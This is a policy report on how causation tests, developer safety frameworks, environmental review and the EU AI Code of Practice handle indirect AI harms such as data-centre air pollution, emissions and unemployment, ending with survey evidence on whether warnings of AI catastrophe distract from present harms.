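Courts have also developed tests based on contribution. In the case of the two fires, many American courts would ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss, and both were. Meta's framework and California's SB 53 use similar language, "substantially contribute" and "materially contribute" respectively. Such tests work well when a harm has a few large causes but badly when it has a thousand tiny ones, because no single one is likely to count as substantial.

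Another approach divides responsibility by share. In 1980, California's Supreme Court applied it to DES, a drug linked to cancer in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. The daughters often couldn't prove which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover damages from the makers in proportion to each one's market share. This approach requires a known total and a fair way to divide it, which exist for pills and tonnes of pollution but not for a loss of trust in elections.

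Courts also have to decide how far along a chain of events responsibility reaches. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a defendant generally remains liable when a third party's foreseeable act intervenes, according to *NEPA in the Supreme Court (Part III)*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. For example, a landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a later break-in. It is unsettled whether American courts can apply state tort law to climate change. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard a case between Boulder County, Colorado, and the oil company Suncor, and one question is whether federal law rules out such claims.

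### Deaths from data-centre pollution under three rules

Data-centre pollution is a good test case because researchers have estimated its death toll. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) updated the figures from *The Unpaid Toll* in *Health-Informed Computing*, using the same government model, COBRA. They estimate that pollution from US data centres' power supply and backup generators caused 433 deaths in 2023 and will cause between 705 and 1,262 in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows.

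The 2023 estimate of deaths is more than eight times SB 53's casualty threshold of 50. The estimate covers all computing, but if AI were responsible for only a fifth of the deaths, the total would be about 87, still above the threshold. A but-for test, a single-incident rule and a capability threshold would each still exclude these deaths.

The industry's pollution as a whole passes the but-for test, since about 433 fewer people would have died in the model without data centres. But frameworks and laws on advanced AI apply to one developer or one AI model at a time. Data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023, so the average is about 2.5 deaths per TWh. The table applies that average to smaller units.

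| Source of demand | Electricity in a year | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One training run (invented example) | 0.1 TWh | 0.25 |
| A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly | 8.8 TWh | 22 |
| Enough demand to reach 50 deaths | 20 TWh | 50 |
| All US data centres, 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 |

A developer would need constant electricity demand of about 2.3 gigawatts to reach 50 deaths a year, which is a lot for one company but no longer implausible. A single model's share is far smaller, and the model might not have caused even that, because another customer would probably have rented the same chips while they were scarce.

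The test is even harder to pass for an individual victim. Han and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that outdoor air pollution caused about 94,000 deaths in the United States in 2019. Even if a doctor knew that air pollution had killed someone, the chance that data centres caused the death would be roughly one in 200. Civil courts normally require a cause to be more likely than not.

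In COBRA, deaths rise roughly in proportion to emissions, so a company responsible for a tenth of the emissions could prevent about a tenth of the deaths by stopping, and the companies' shares add up to the total. The collapse of a town's economy can't be divided among firms this way, because the first few hundred to automate might do little harm and the next few might cause the collapse.

A single-incident rule would also exclude ordinary pollution, although pollution from a blackout could come close to meeting it. Han and colleagues estimate that backup generators at Virginia's data centres cause 13 to 19 deaths a year if they emit 10% of what their permits allow, and about 130 to 190 at the full limit. According to a Virginia state report that they cite, a data centre could reach its annual limit within a few days of an extended outage.

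The definition the California Legislature adopted would exclude even these deaths, because none of its three routes to harm covers simply running a model on diesel power.

A capability threshold doesn't reflect how much electricity a model uses or where it runs, though the same model can do more damage in some places than in others. In a simulation based on one technology company's 13 US sites, Han and colleagues found that moving flexible computing work to places and times with less harmful power could cut estimated health costs by about a quarter, while slightly reducing electricity costs and carbon emissions.

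### Tracing pollution to one site

Han and colleagues warn that their estimates don't establish the effect of any one site or assign responsibility for any individual's death. Much stronger evidence now exists for one site in Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel. They calculated the difference between levels near the turbines and levels 10 to 20 kilometres away, then compared it with the difference on the same days and hours in the two previous years.

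From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within five kilometres of the turbines rose by about half relative to the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the United States. The increase grew with the number of turbines and extended downwind. Two nearby power stations couldn't explain it, because it would have required about 75 times their combined emissions. The but-for test works well for this gas at this site, since the researchers have good evidence of what the air would have been like without the turbines.

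The number of deaths is less certain. Qiang and colleagues estimated the turbines' emissions from equipment records and used air-quality models to calculate that these emissions would cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. Using a more recent study of how fine particles affect health raises the estimate to about 8.5. Neither figure includes deaths from ozone or from particles that the turbines emit directly. Over 80% of the deaths would be outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines, so its regulators have less reason to demand cleaner ones.

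Better attribution doesn't bring the pollution within SB 53's threshold. Four deaths a year are far fewer than 50, and the hundreds of deaths across the country come from many sites and power stations.

Environmental law limits emissions without requiring proof that they caused a death. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a law firm's survey of lawsuits over data centres, describes a Clean Air Act lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against xAI and the subsidiary that runs its turbines. The NAACP alleges that the companies built and operated more than 33 turbines without the required permits. The companies reply that the turbines are "mobile sources", exempt from these permits, because they sit on trailers and are expected to stay for less than a year. The US Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds.

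Qiang and colleagues suggest a standard that would apply to each turbine wherever it is moved. Turbines without catalytic equipment to remove nitrogen oxides generated about 78% of the electricity but 98% of the nitrogen oxide emissions. On a new turbine, the equipment's health benefits over 30 years are worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost, but over one temporary stay they are worth less than it costs. Assessing the turbine over its whole working life would therefore justify equipment that would seem too expensive if each site were assessed separately. An inspector could enforce the standard without knowing anything about the AI models that the turbines power.

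### What evaluations and incident trackers miss

The effects of AI systems on work or politics are much harder to observe than exhaust from a turbine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the first step in managing risk, which includes setting the scope, determines which impacts get attention, whom the organisation consults and how it measures success. AI companies mostly set the scope around a model. A typical capability evaluation tests one model at a time, so it can't detect what happens when thousands of firms adopt similar models at once.

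Incident databases cover more kinds of harm, but they still record one event at a time. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes how the university's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate reports from a public database in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT warns that because the scale rates individual incidents, it doesn't capture "diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as the displacement of workers. The reports are also voluntary. For both reasons, a low number of catastrophic incidents is no evidence that cumulative harm is small. The EU's reporting rules for the most capable models have a similar limit because they also concern serious incidents.

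Companies could look for harms that neither method reveals, but few had promised to when the risk-management group SaferAI examined their frameworks. Its December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework didn't mention it to 100% if the framework met it to the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

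Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best provisions of all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. On finding unknown kinds of risk, for example through open-ended testing, every company scored between 0 and 10%. On a separate criterion about identifying new risks after release, Meta and Cohere scored 50%, but most companies scored 10% or less. Meta also scored 75% for its plan to add newly discovered risks to its assessments. That plan takes effect only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it might never apply to a slow economic harm.

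These scores measure written promises, not what the companies do or how well they do it. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since issued new versions, so the rankings are out of date.

The near-zero scores for looking for unknown risks also have little bearing on pollution, which companies already know about. A more relevant criterion was whether a company explained why it had left out known risks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. The failure to look for unknown risks matters more for cumulative harms that nobody has yet described.

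### Methods from safety engineering

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) might find some of these harms earlier. The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from a theory that treats accidents as failures of control as well as failures of parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then map who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. Finally, they look for actions that would be dangerous to take, to omit, or to take at the wrong time.

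In Mississippi, for instance, regulators need measurements to know whether to restrict the turbines. The nearest recently active official nitrogen dioxide monitor is about 25 kilometres away, outside the affected area, and no one continuously monitors the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions. An STPA analyst would probably notice the missing information even if every turbine worked as designed.

Researchers have only begun to try STPA on advanced AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to one published scenario and found that it could identify causes that less structured methods might miss. Wider social harms are harder to analyze this way because engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, whereas people disagree about which effects of AI are harmful (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024).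 STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each route to harm is, so it can't supply a threshold by itself.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For advanced AI, the argument is typically that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. None of these arguments would cover damage from a model that does what its users want. A safety case for indirect harm would need a different main claim, such as that a data centre's emissions will stay below a limit, or that a hospital could keep operating if its AI systems failed. Meter readings could support the first claim, and regular drills could support the second. It is much less clear what evidence could show that a model won't contribute to a gradual loss of human control over the economy, and safety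 cases of that kind are still only an idea.

### Indicators for a whole society

Governments could watch for harm across society without tracing it to any model. A central bank can respond to rising inflation by raising interest rates without working out which shops put up their prices. Similarly, a government could track workers' share of national income, or how much mining and construction automated systems do, and commit to a review if the figure crossed a set level.

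Statistical agencies already publish workers' share of income, and the IEA estimates data centres' electricity use. But workers' share depends on trade, taxes and the strength of unions as well as on AI, and it might stay steady until AI could do almost every job. An indicator like this might therefore give a false alarm or a late one. Even an accurate alarm would be a better reason for a tax or a new law than for stopping one developer, because it would not show whose models were responsible.

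### Environmental review after *Seven County*

Environmental impact assessment has a much longer record than these other tools. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as approving a railway. The duty is procedural, so an agency that has studied the damage properly can still approve the project. Lawyers have long argued about how far along the causal chain the study must go.

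The Supreme Court narrowed that duty in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case involved a planned railway in Utah, about 85 miles long, that would carry crude oil to the national rail network. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the line without a detailed study of the extra drilling it would encourage or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court ruled that the Board should have considered both, since the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production.

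The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, though the justices gave different reasons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains. Five justices held that an agency can draw a "manageable line" around the project it is reviewing and leave out projects separate in time or place, and that judges must defer to any reasonable line. A court "may not invoke but-for causation or mere foreseeability" to demand a study of every project that might follow, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS reverses DC Circuit, narrows environmental statute*. An indirect effect can therefore pass the but-for test and still fall outside the review.

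The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that the Board could not lawfully reject a railway because of the cargo it would carry, so studying the oil's effects could not have changed its decision. Their reasoning resembles the argument for limiting AI safeguards to harms that developers can control.

Critics of the ruling doubt its account of causation. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) argues that tort law holds people liable for the foreseeable acts of others, whereas NEPA only requires agencies to study them, so NEPA's test should if anything be looser. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* adds that if the Board had rejected the railway, owners of oil rights could have sued, because courts would have accepted the link between the railway and their lost income. The Court's defenders can reply that long studies delay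 useful projects, and that each additional causal link an agency must study gives opponents another reason to sue.

Both criticisms suggest that a duty to study or report a possible harm can be justified by weaker causal evidence than a duty to pay damages or halt a project. But NEPA studies can take years, so this reasoning would apply to AI developers only if their reporting duty were much lighter.

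WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of decisions since the ruling, found that federal agencies won more than 80% of the time. They were most vulnerable when they ignored cumulative effects, but many agencies' new procedures no longer require a separate study of those. Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) concludes that the ruling in effect overturned an earlier decision that required the federal energy regulator to consider emissions from power stations downstream of the projects it approves. A federal agency approving a gas pipeline for a data centre could still choose to study pollution from the power station the pipeline supplies, but a court would probably not order it to.

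The federal government is also reducing reviews of data centres themselves. Arnold & Porter describe an executive order that directs agencies to create new NEPA exemptions for data centres. Some states have their own review laws, which *Seven County* doesn't govern. In June 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled that a city had not justified its decision to skip a full environmental study of a data centre. In Wisconsin, the Sierra Club is suing the state's natural resources agency over whether such a review should include connected facilities such as power generation.

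All these reviews concern construction. A company that releases a model on its own initiative doesn't trigger NEPA, because no federal agency has approved a project. Environmental review can therefore cover AI's operational footprint, but it doesn't currently cover the effects of what models do.

### Where developer thresholds fit

A threshold for a single developer works best when that developer's contribution to the harm is measurable and changing it would change the outcome. The table applies these two conditions to several indirect harms.

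| Indirect harm | Can anyone measure one developer's contribution? | Would one developer's action change the outcome? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crop disease designed with a model's help | Partly, by testing the model | Yes, while few models have the ability | A capability threshold |
| Large-scale fraud using AI | Partly, through tests and records of use | Somewhat, until fraudsters switch models | Developer tests, alongside fraud law |
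| Air pollution from a data centre's own turbines | Yes | Yes, for the people who breathe it | An emission limit that a regulator enforces |
| AI's share of climate change | Yes, in tonnes of carbon dioxide | Hardly | A cap or price on emissions from every industry |
| Mass unemployment or dependence on automated firms | Not reliably | Probably not, because customers would use a rival | Economy-wide laws, public monitoring and reports from developers |

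The crop disease belongs in company frameworks because it depends on an ability that a developer can test for and withhold. Air pollution and carbon emissions belong mainly in environmental law, though a developer could set itself a stricter limit where that law is weak.

Reporting would be worthwhile for all five. Han and colleagues point out that companies preparing energy reports already collect much of the information needed to estimate health effects, such as a data centre's location, electricity use and on-site fuel. Records of how customers use a model would cost more to compile and might reveal trade secrets, but a regulator could receive them in confidence.

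The answer for unemployment and dependence would change if one company supplied most of the systems that run other businesses. Its customers would have few rivals to switch to, so its decisions could change the outcome, and its records would cover much of the harm. A government could then reasonably set a limit for that company alone, perhaps on how quickly it expanded into essential services such as food distribution.

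## How the European Union narrowed its list of systemic risks

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the European Union negotiated in public over which harms AI developers should have to assess. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines broadly. Independent experts turned that definition into a Code of Practice through three drafts and a final text. The first draft listed six risks that every signatory would have to assess, and the final Code lists four. The experts dropped large-scale discrimination from the required list. Environmental harm was never on it, though it is among the examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks.

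### A broad definition with narrow conditions

Under the Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society in general.
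- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and their customers.

The effects in the second condition are broad enough to include serious pollution, and environmental protection is part of the Act's stated purpose. But the Act's introductory examples of systemic risk mention discrimination and threats to privacy, not environmental damage, so the initial case for listing environmental damage was weaker than for those two.

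The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. The Act, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers of such models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Signing the Code is voluntary. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duty and must show in another way that they have met it.

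### From six required risks to four

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, chose the chairs who wrote the Code. It published their first draft on 14 November 2024. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the draft's six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The draft left room for others, such as risks to public health.

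Hugging Face thought the list followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers too closely. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that accidents from careless deployment were more likely than most of the listed dangers. For example, faulty AI-written code might cause a worldwide computer outage. Hugging Face suggested three replacement categories, none of which covered environmental harm.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, December 2024) cut the list to five risks by making automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". It kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the list and put the environment and non-human welfare in a separate list of risks that signatories would commit to considering.

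The chairs said they chose the five by starting with the legal definition and features such as speed and irreversibility. They then asked whether major international guidance recognised each risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess at least part of it.

Carbon emissions would do fairly well on these practical questions. A developer can meter its electricity use, and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treated environmental harm as a systemic risk. Manipulation is on the list even though it is harder to measure. Emissions fit the legal condition about capabilities less well, but at this stage the chairs only encouraged signatories to apply that condition when looking for further risks.

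The third draft, in March 2025, required providers to assess four risks. It moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", along with other threats to fundamental rights such as loss of privacy. It dropped the environment from the list altogether, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by a digital rights group. The preamble to the draft itself, Oliver and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), still included environmental protection among the aims.

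| Version | Required risks | Discrimination | Environment and non-human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Required | Not among the six |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Required, if illegal and large-scale | Signatories must consider them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional | Environment omitted, according to CDT |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Four | An example to draw on | Examples to draw on |

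### The reasons for making risks optional

The chairs accepted that the optional risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", according to a passage that CDT quotes. The laws they named cover data protection, online platforms and competition in digital markets. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from campaign groups and researchers, lists three further arguments for the change. The first is that many companies already used frameworks built around the four risks, so a similar Code would be easier to follow. The second is that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. The third is that a systemic risk has to result from high-impact capabilities.

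CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and not to the models those systems are built on. The company that sells the tool may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the model. The platform law's risk assessments cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

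None of the laws named in that passage is an environmental law. The EU does cap emissions from power stations, which is a good reason to leave the carbon emissions of data centres in the EU to climate policy. But the cap doesn't cover a data centre in Texas, or damage that a model's users do to a forest. The argument about products and models is also weaker for the operational footprint, because training uses electricity before any product exists.

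The argument about capabilities better explains why the environment was left out, because it applies however serious the damage is and whether or not another law deals with it. If the chairs read the condition correctly, even an enormous harm can fall outside the definition.

### Protests from legislators and campaigners

In late March, seven current and former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports their alarm that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They argued that the chairs had confused which models the rules cover with which risks developers must assess. In their view, capabilities help to decide which models are covered, but the developer of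 a covered model should have to assess all of its systemic risks.

The campaigners' letter supported this reading. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights. They objected that the third draft let developers choose which of the optional risks to examine, instead of requiring an investigation. Outside assessors would then check only the risks the developer had selected.

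CDT also pointed out that an optional risk would have no defined unacceptable level if nobody selected it. For each required risk, a developer had to define that level and plan how it would decide to withhold a model.

The legislators and campaigners were mainly defending people's rights and children's safety. CDT mentioned the environment in one brief passage, and the campaigners did not ask in their letter for environmental risks to be put back on the list. So few of the people who wanted a broader Code were pressing for it to cover environmental harm in particular.

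### What industry asked for

Companies wanted a narrower Code than the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the chairs to include only risks that a developer can assess in the model itself. It proposed making the assessment of harmful manipulation optional, because manipulation depends heavily on how a company builds and deploys a product. It also opposed compulsory outside assessment and the reporting of near misses.

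The same paper asked the chairs to remove a duty to document the computing that a model needs to answer requests. It said the duty went beyond the Act, which it read as covering only computing used in development. Removing the duty would make it harder to estimate how much energy a widely used model consumes.

Twelve digital industry associations called the third draft "encouraging" but "still insufficient", as Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports. Their main concern was the reporting burden.

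Neither side got everything it wanted. Manipulation stayed on the required list, but discrimination did not return to it. The final Code generally requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already found safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, welcomed the final text as simpler and closer to the law but still thought its testing duties were too broad and vague.

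### How the final Code identifies a risk

The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, appeared in July 2025. It gives developers two ways to identify systemic risks: a list of four that every signatory must assess (CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and a three-step search for others.

1. **Make a list.** The developer lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, economic security, the concentration of power, the environment and non-human welfare.
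2. **Analyse each risk.** The developer considers the nature of each risk and its possible sources, such as a model's abilities, its tendencies and the number of people using it.
3. **Decide which risks are systemic.** The developer keeps those that fit the definition and drops the rest.

In the second step, the three conditions from the Act are classed as "essential" characteristics and six others as "contributing": the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate damage.

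The final Code is therefore stricter than the third draft in one respect, because signatories have to consider the broader examples when making the list. But signatories also filter the list themselves, and the condition about capabilities, which the second draft only encouraged them to use, is now essential.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe the result as a compromise between people concerned with extreme dangers and people concerned with rights. They doubt that developers or the AI Office will pay much attention to the environment in practice, because the Code focuses on the four required risks.

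### Where an environmental risk drops out

The carbon emissions from training and running a large model easily pass the first step, since the environment is one of the Code's examples. They also have several contributing characteristics, since they are hard to reverse, can set off other harms and rise as more people use the model. It is harder to show that they have the essential characteristics, especially that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

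Hacker and colleagues identify three ways to read that requirement. The strictest reading requires the whole category of risk to be specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude emissions, since every model uses electricity. It would also exclude help with cyberattacks, which older models can provide too, so the chairs can't have intended this reading.

Under a second reading of the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with a biological weapon qualifies if a new model gives an attacker much more of it than an older model does. Hacker and colleagues think this reading fits the Act best, partly because the Act describes systemic risk as increasing with models' capabilities.

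The broadest reading requires only that advanced models have the relevant capability, even if older ones share it. It could cover harms from ordinary capabilities such as generating text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this reading but conclude that it conflicts with the AI Office's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

They argue that emissions qualify even under the second reading. Larger models generally need more computing, and models that reason at length use more energy for each answer. The Act uses training compute as a sign of high-impact capabilities, so the models it covers will usually be those that took the most energy to train.

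However, a risk can be greater in advanced models without coming from their capabilities. If a developer switched a model from gas to solar power, the model's emissions would fall sharply but its capabilities would not change. Removing its knowledge of pathogens, by contrast, would reduce the risk of a biological attack. Newer models can also do a given task with far less energy than older ones. A developer could reasonably conclude that emissions depend on hardware, power supply and amount of use, and drop emissions from the list.

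The other two conditions are less of an obstacle, but emissions don't clearly meet them either. Hacker and colleagues argue that climate damage affects the EU market through its economic costs, which the European Central Bank has studied. A developer could answer that one model's share of those costs is tiny. Emissions also don't obviously spread "across the value chain" the way a flaw in a model does, although customers add to a model's electricity consumption when they use it.

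Other environmental risks fare differently.

| Risk | Specific to advanced capabilities? | Significant impact on the EU market? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions from a model's data centres | Disputed | Arguable, through climate damage | Developer can drop it |
| Air pollution from turbines in Mississippi | No | No | Drops out |
| A model that makes oil much cheaper to extract | Only if older software can't do nearly as much | Plausible | Could stay on the list |
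| Farm software that makes animals suffer more | Probably not | Plausible, through food prices | Probably drops out |
| A crop disease designed with a model's help | Yes, if the model adds a great deal | Yes | Probably covered already as a biological risk |

The oil example is the most likely to stay on the list without belonging to a required category, because the harm comes from something the model can do and would spread as more companies used it. But the developer would need evidence that its model did much more than existing software. The farm example has the further problem that the Act refers to effects on society as a whole, which doesn't clearly cover animals, even though the Code includes their welfare among its examples.

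Developers also have an incentive to leave out a risk when it is unclear whether it counts as systemic. Once a developer identifies a risk as systemic, it has to write scenarios, evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. A company that added environmental harm would take on all of this work, while a competitor could decide that the harm isn't a systemic risk and avoid it.

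Hacker and colleagues propose removing both the link to the most advanced models and the condition about the EU market. A separate rule could still limit the law's heaviest duties to large developers or powerful models. Under the present definition, an older model can stop being among the most advanced when better ones appear, even though people use it as much as before and it does the same harm. The proposal would correct this odd result. It would also bring many more risks under the definition, so developers would need another way to decide which deserved the most work.

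### Reporting harm after it happens

The Code does require signatories to report serious environmental harm after it occurs. They must notify the AI Office within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. The same deadline applies to serious harm to health or property and to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

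These reporting rules treat causation more broadly than the search for risks does. A reasonable suspicion that the model's involvement led to the harm, "directly or indirectly", is enough to require a report. The harm doesn't have to be specific to advanced capabilities. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant misread a sensor and released toxic waste into a river. The developer would have to report the spill even if it had decided, before releasing the model, that such accidents were not a systemic risk.

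This difference makes some sense, because a report takes much less work than a full assessment before release, and it is easier to write about an accident that has happened than to predict one. Reports can also affect later assessments, because developers must take serious incidents into account the next time they list risks. After the spill, developers would find it harder to leave chemical accidents off that list, though these accidents would still have to meet the three essential conditions.

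But the rule is poorly suited to slow damage. A report has to give at least approximate start and end dates for the incident and describe the model outputs that led to it. Emissions from a data centre have no such dates and don't result from any particular output. Gradual harm to the climate could therefore be left out of both the assessment before release and the report afterwards.

### What signatories and regulators have done since

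OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The documents signatories have published since then closely follow the required list. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the four required risks and has no category for the environment, animal welfare or discrimination. Google's four domains are also close to the required list.

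OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main safety framework three months before the final Code appeared, but its governance framework now covers manipulation, as the Code requires. The environment, which the Code includes only as an example, has not gained a similar category. This suggests that being on the required list affects which risks companies assess, even when they doubt they can measure them.

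The public documents don't fully describe the search for further risks. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires developers to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company may have considered emissions, decided they didn't qualify as a systemic risk and recorded its reasons in a file that outsiders can't see. The AI Office is much better placed to check, because it receives the full frameworks and can ask for records of key decisions.

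Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office could most easily act against a signatory that had skipped the search or kept no record of it. It would be harder to penalise a company that had considered environmental harm and rejected it as a systemic risk, because the company could cite the condition about capabilities in both the Code and the Act. The AI Office could settle the matter for every developer by stating in its guidelines whether energy use can count as specific to high-impact capabilities. During the drafting, it suggested that parts of the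 list might fit better in guidelines than in the Code, since the definition has to mean the same for companies that never signed.

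## What a narrow or broad agenda does to attention and political support

Surveys provide little evidence that warnings about an AI catastrophe make the public care less about AI's present harms, but they can't show whether such warnings draw money or legislators' time away from those harms. There is also little evidence that covering fewer harms helps a bill pass, because the bills available for comparison differ more in what they require of developers than in which harms they cover. Opposition to data centres is popular and has produced local laws, but campaigners have mostly argued about electricity prices, water and tax breaks rather than what AI models can do.

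### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial, which assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

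One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would vary between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

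The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
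| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

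The headlines about catastrophe do not seem to have distracted people from present harms, since only one rating of those harms fell. In Study 2, with 3,000 participants, people who read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter somewhat less, but the result just missed statistical significance and did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. A small effect on that measure is still possible, but most of the changes were increases. In Study 3, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

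Some people who work on catastrophic risk have read too much into these experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read a handful of headlines once, which is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. They could also worry about every risk at once, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. The researchers asked about signing a petition and about support for AI policies, but the main article reports results only for beliefs.

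The experiments also provide little evidence about the environment in particular, because the present harms that Hoes and Gilardi emphasise are bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Someone who worries about losing their job to AI may never have thought about a data centre's water supply.

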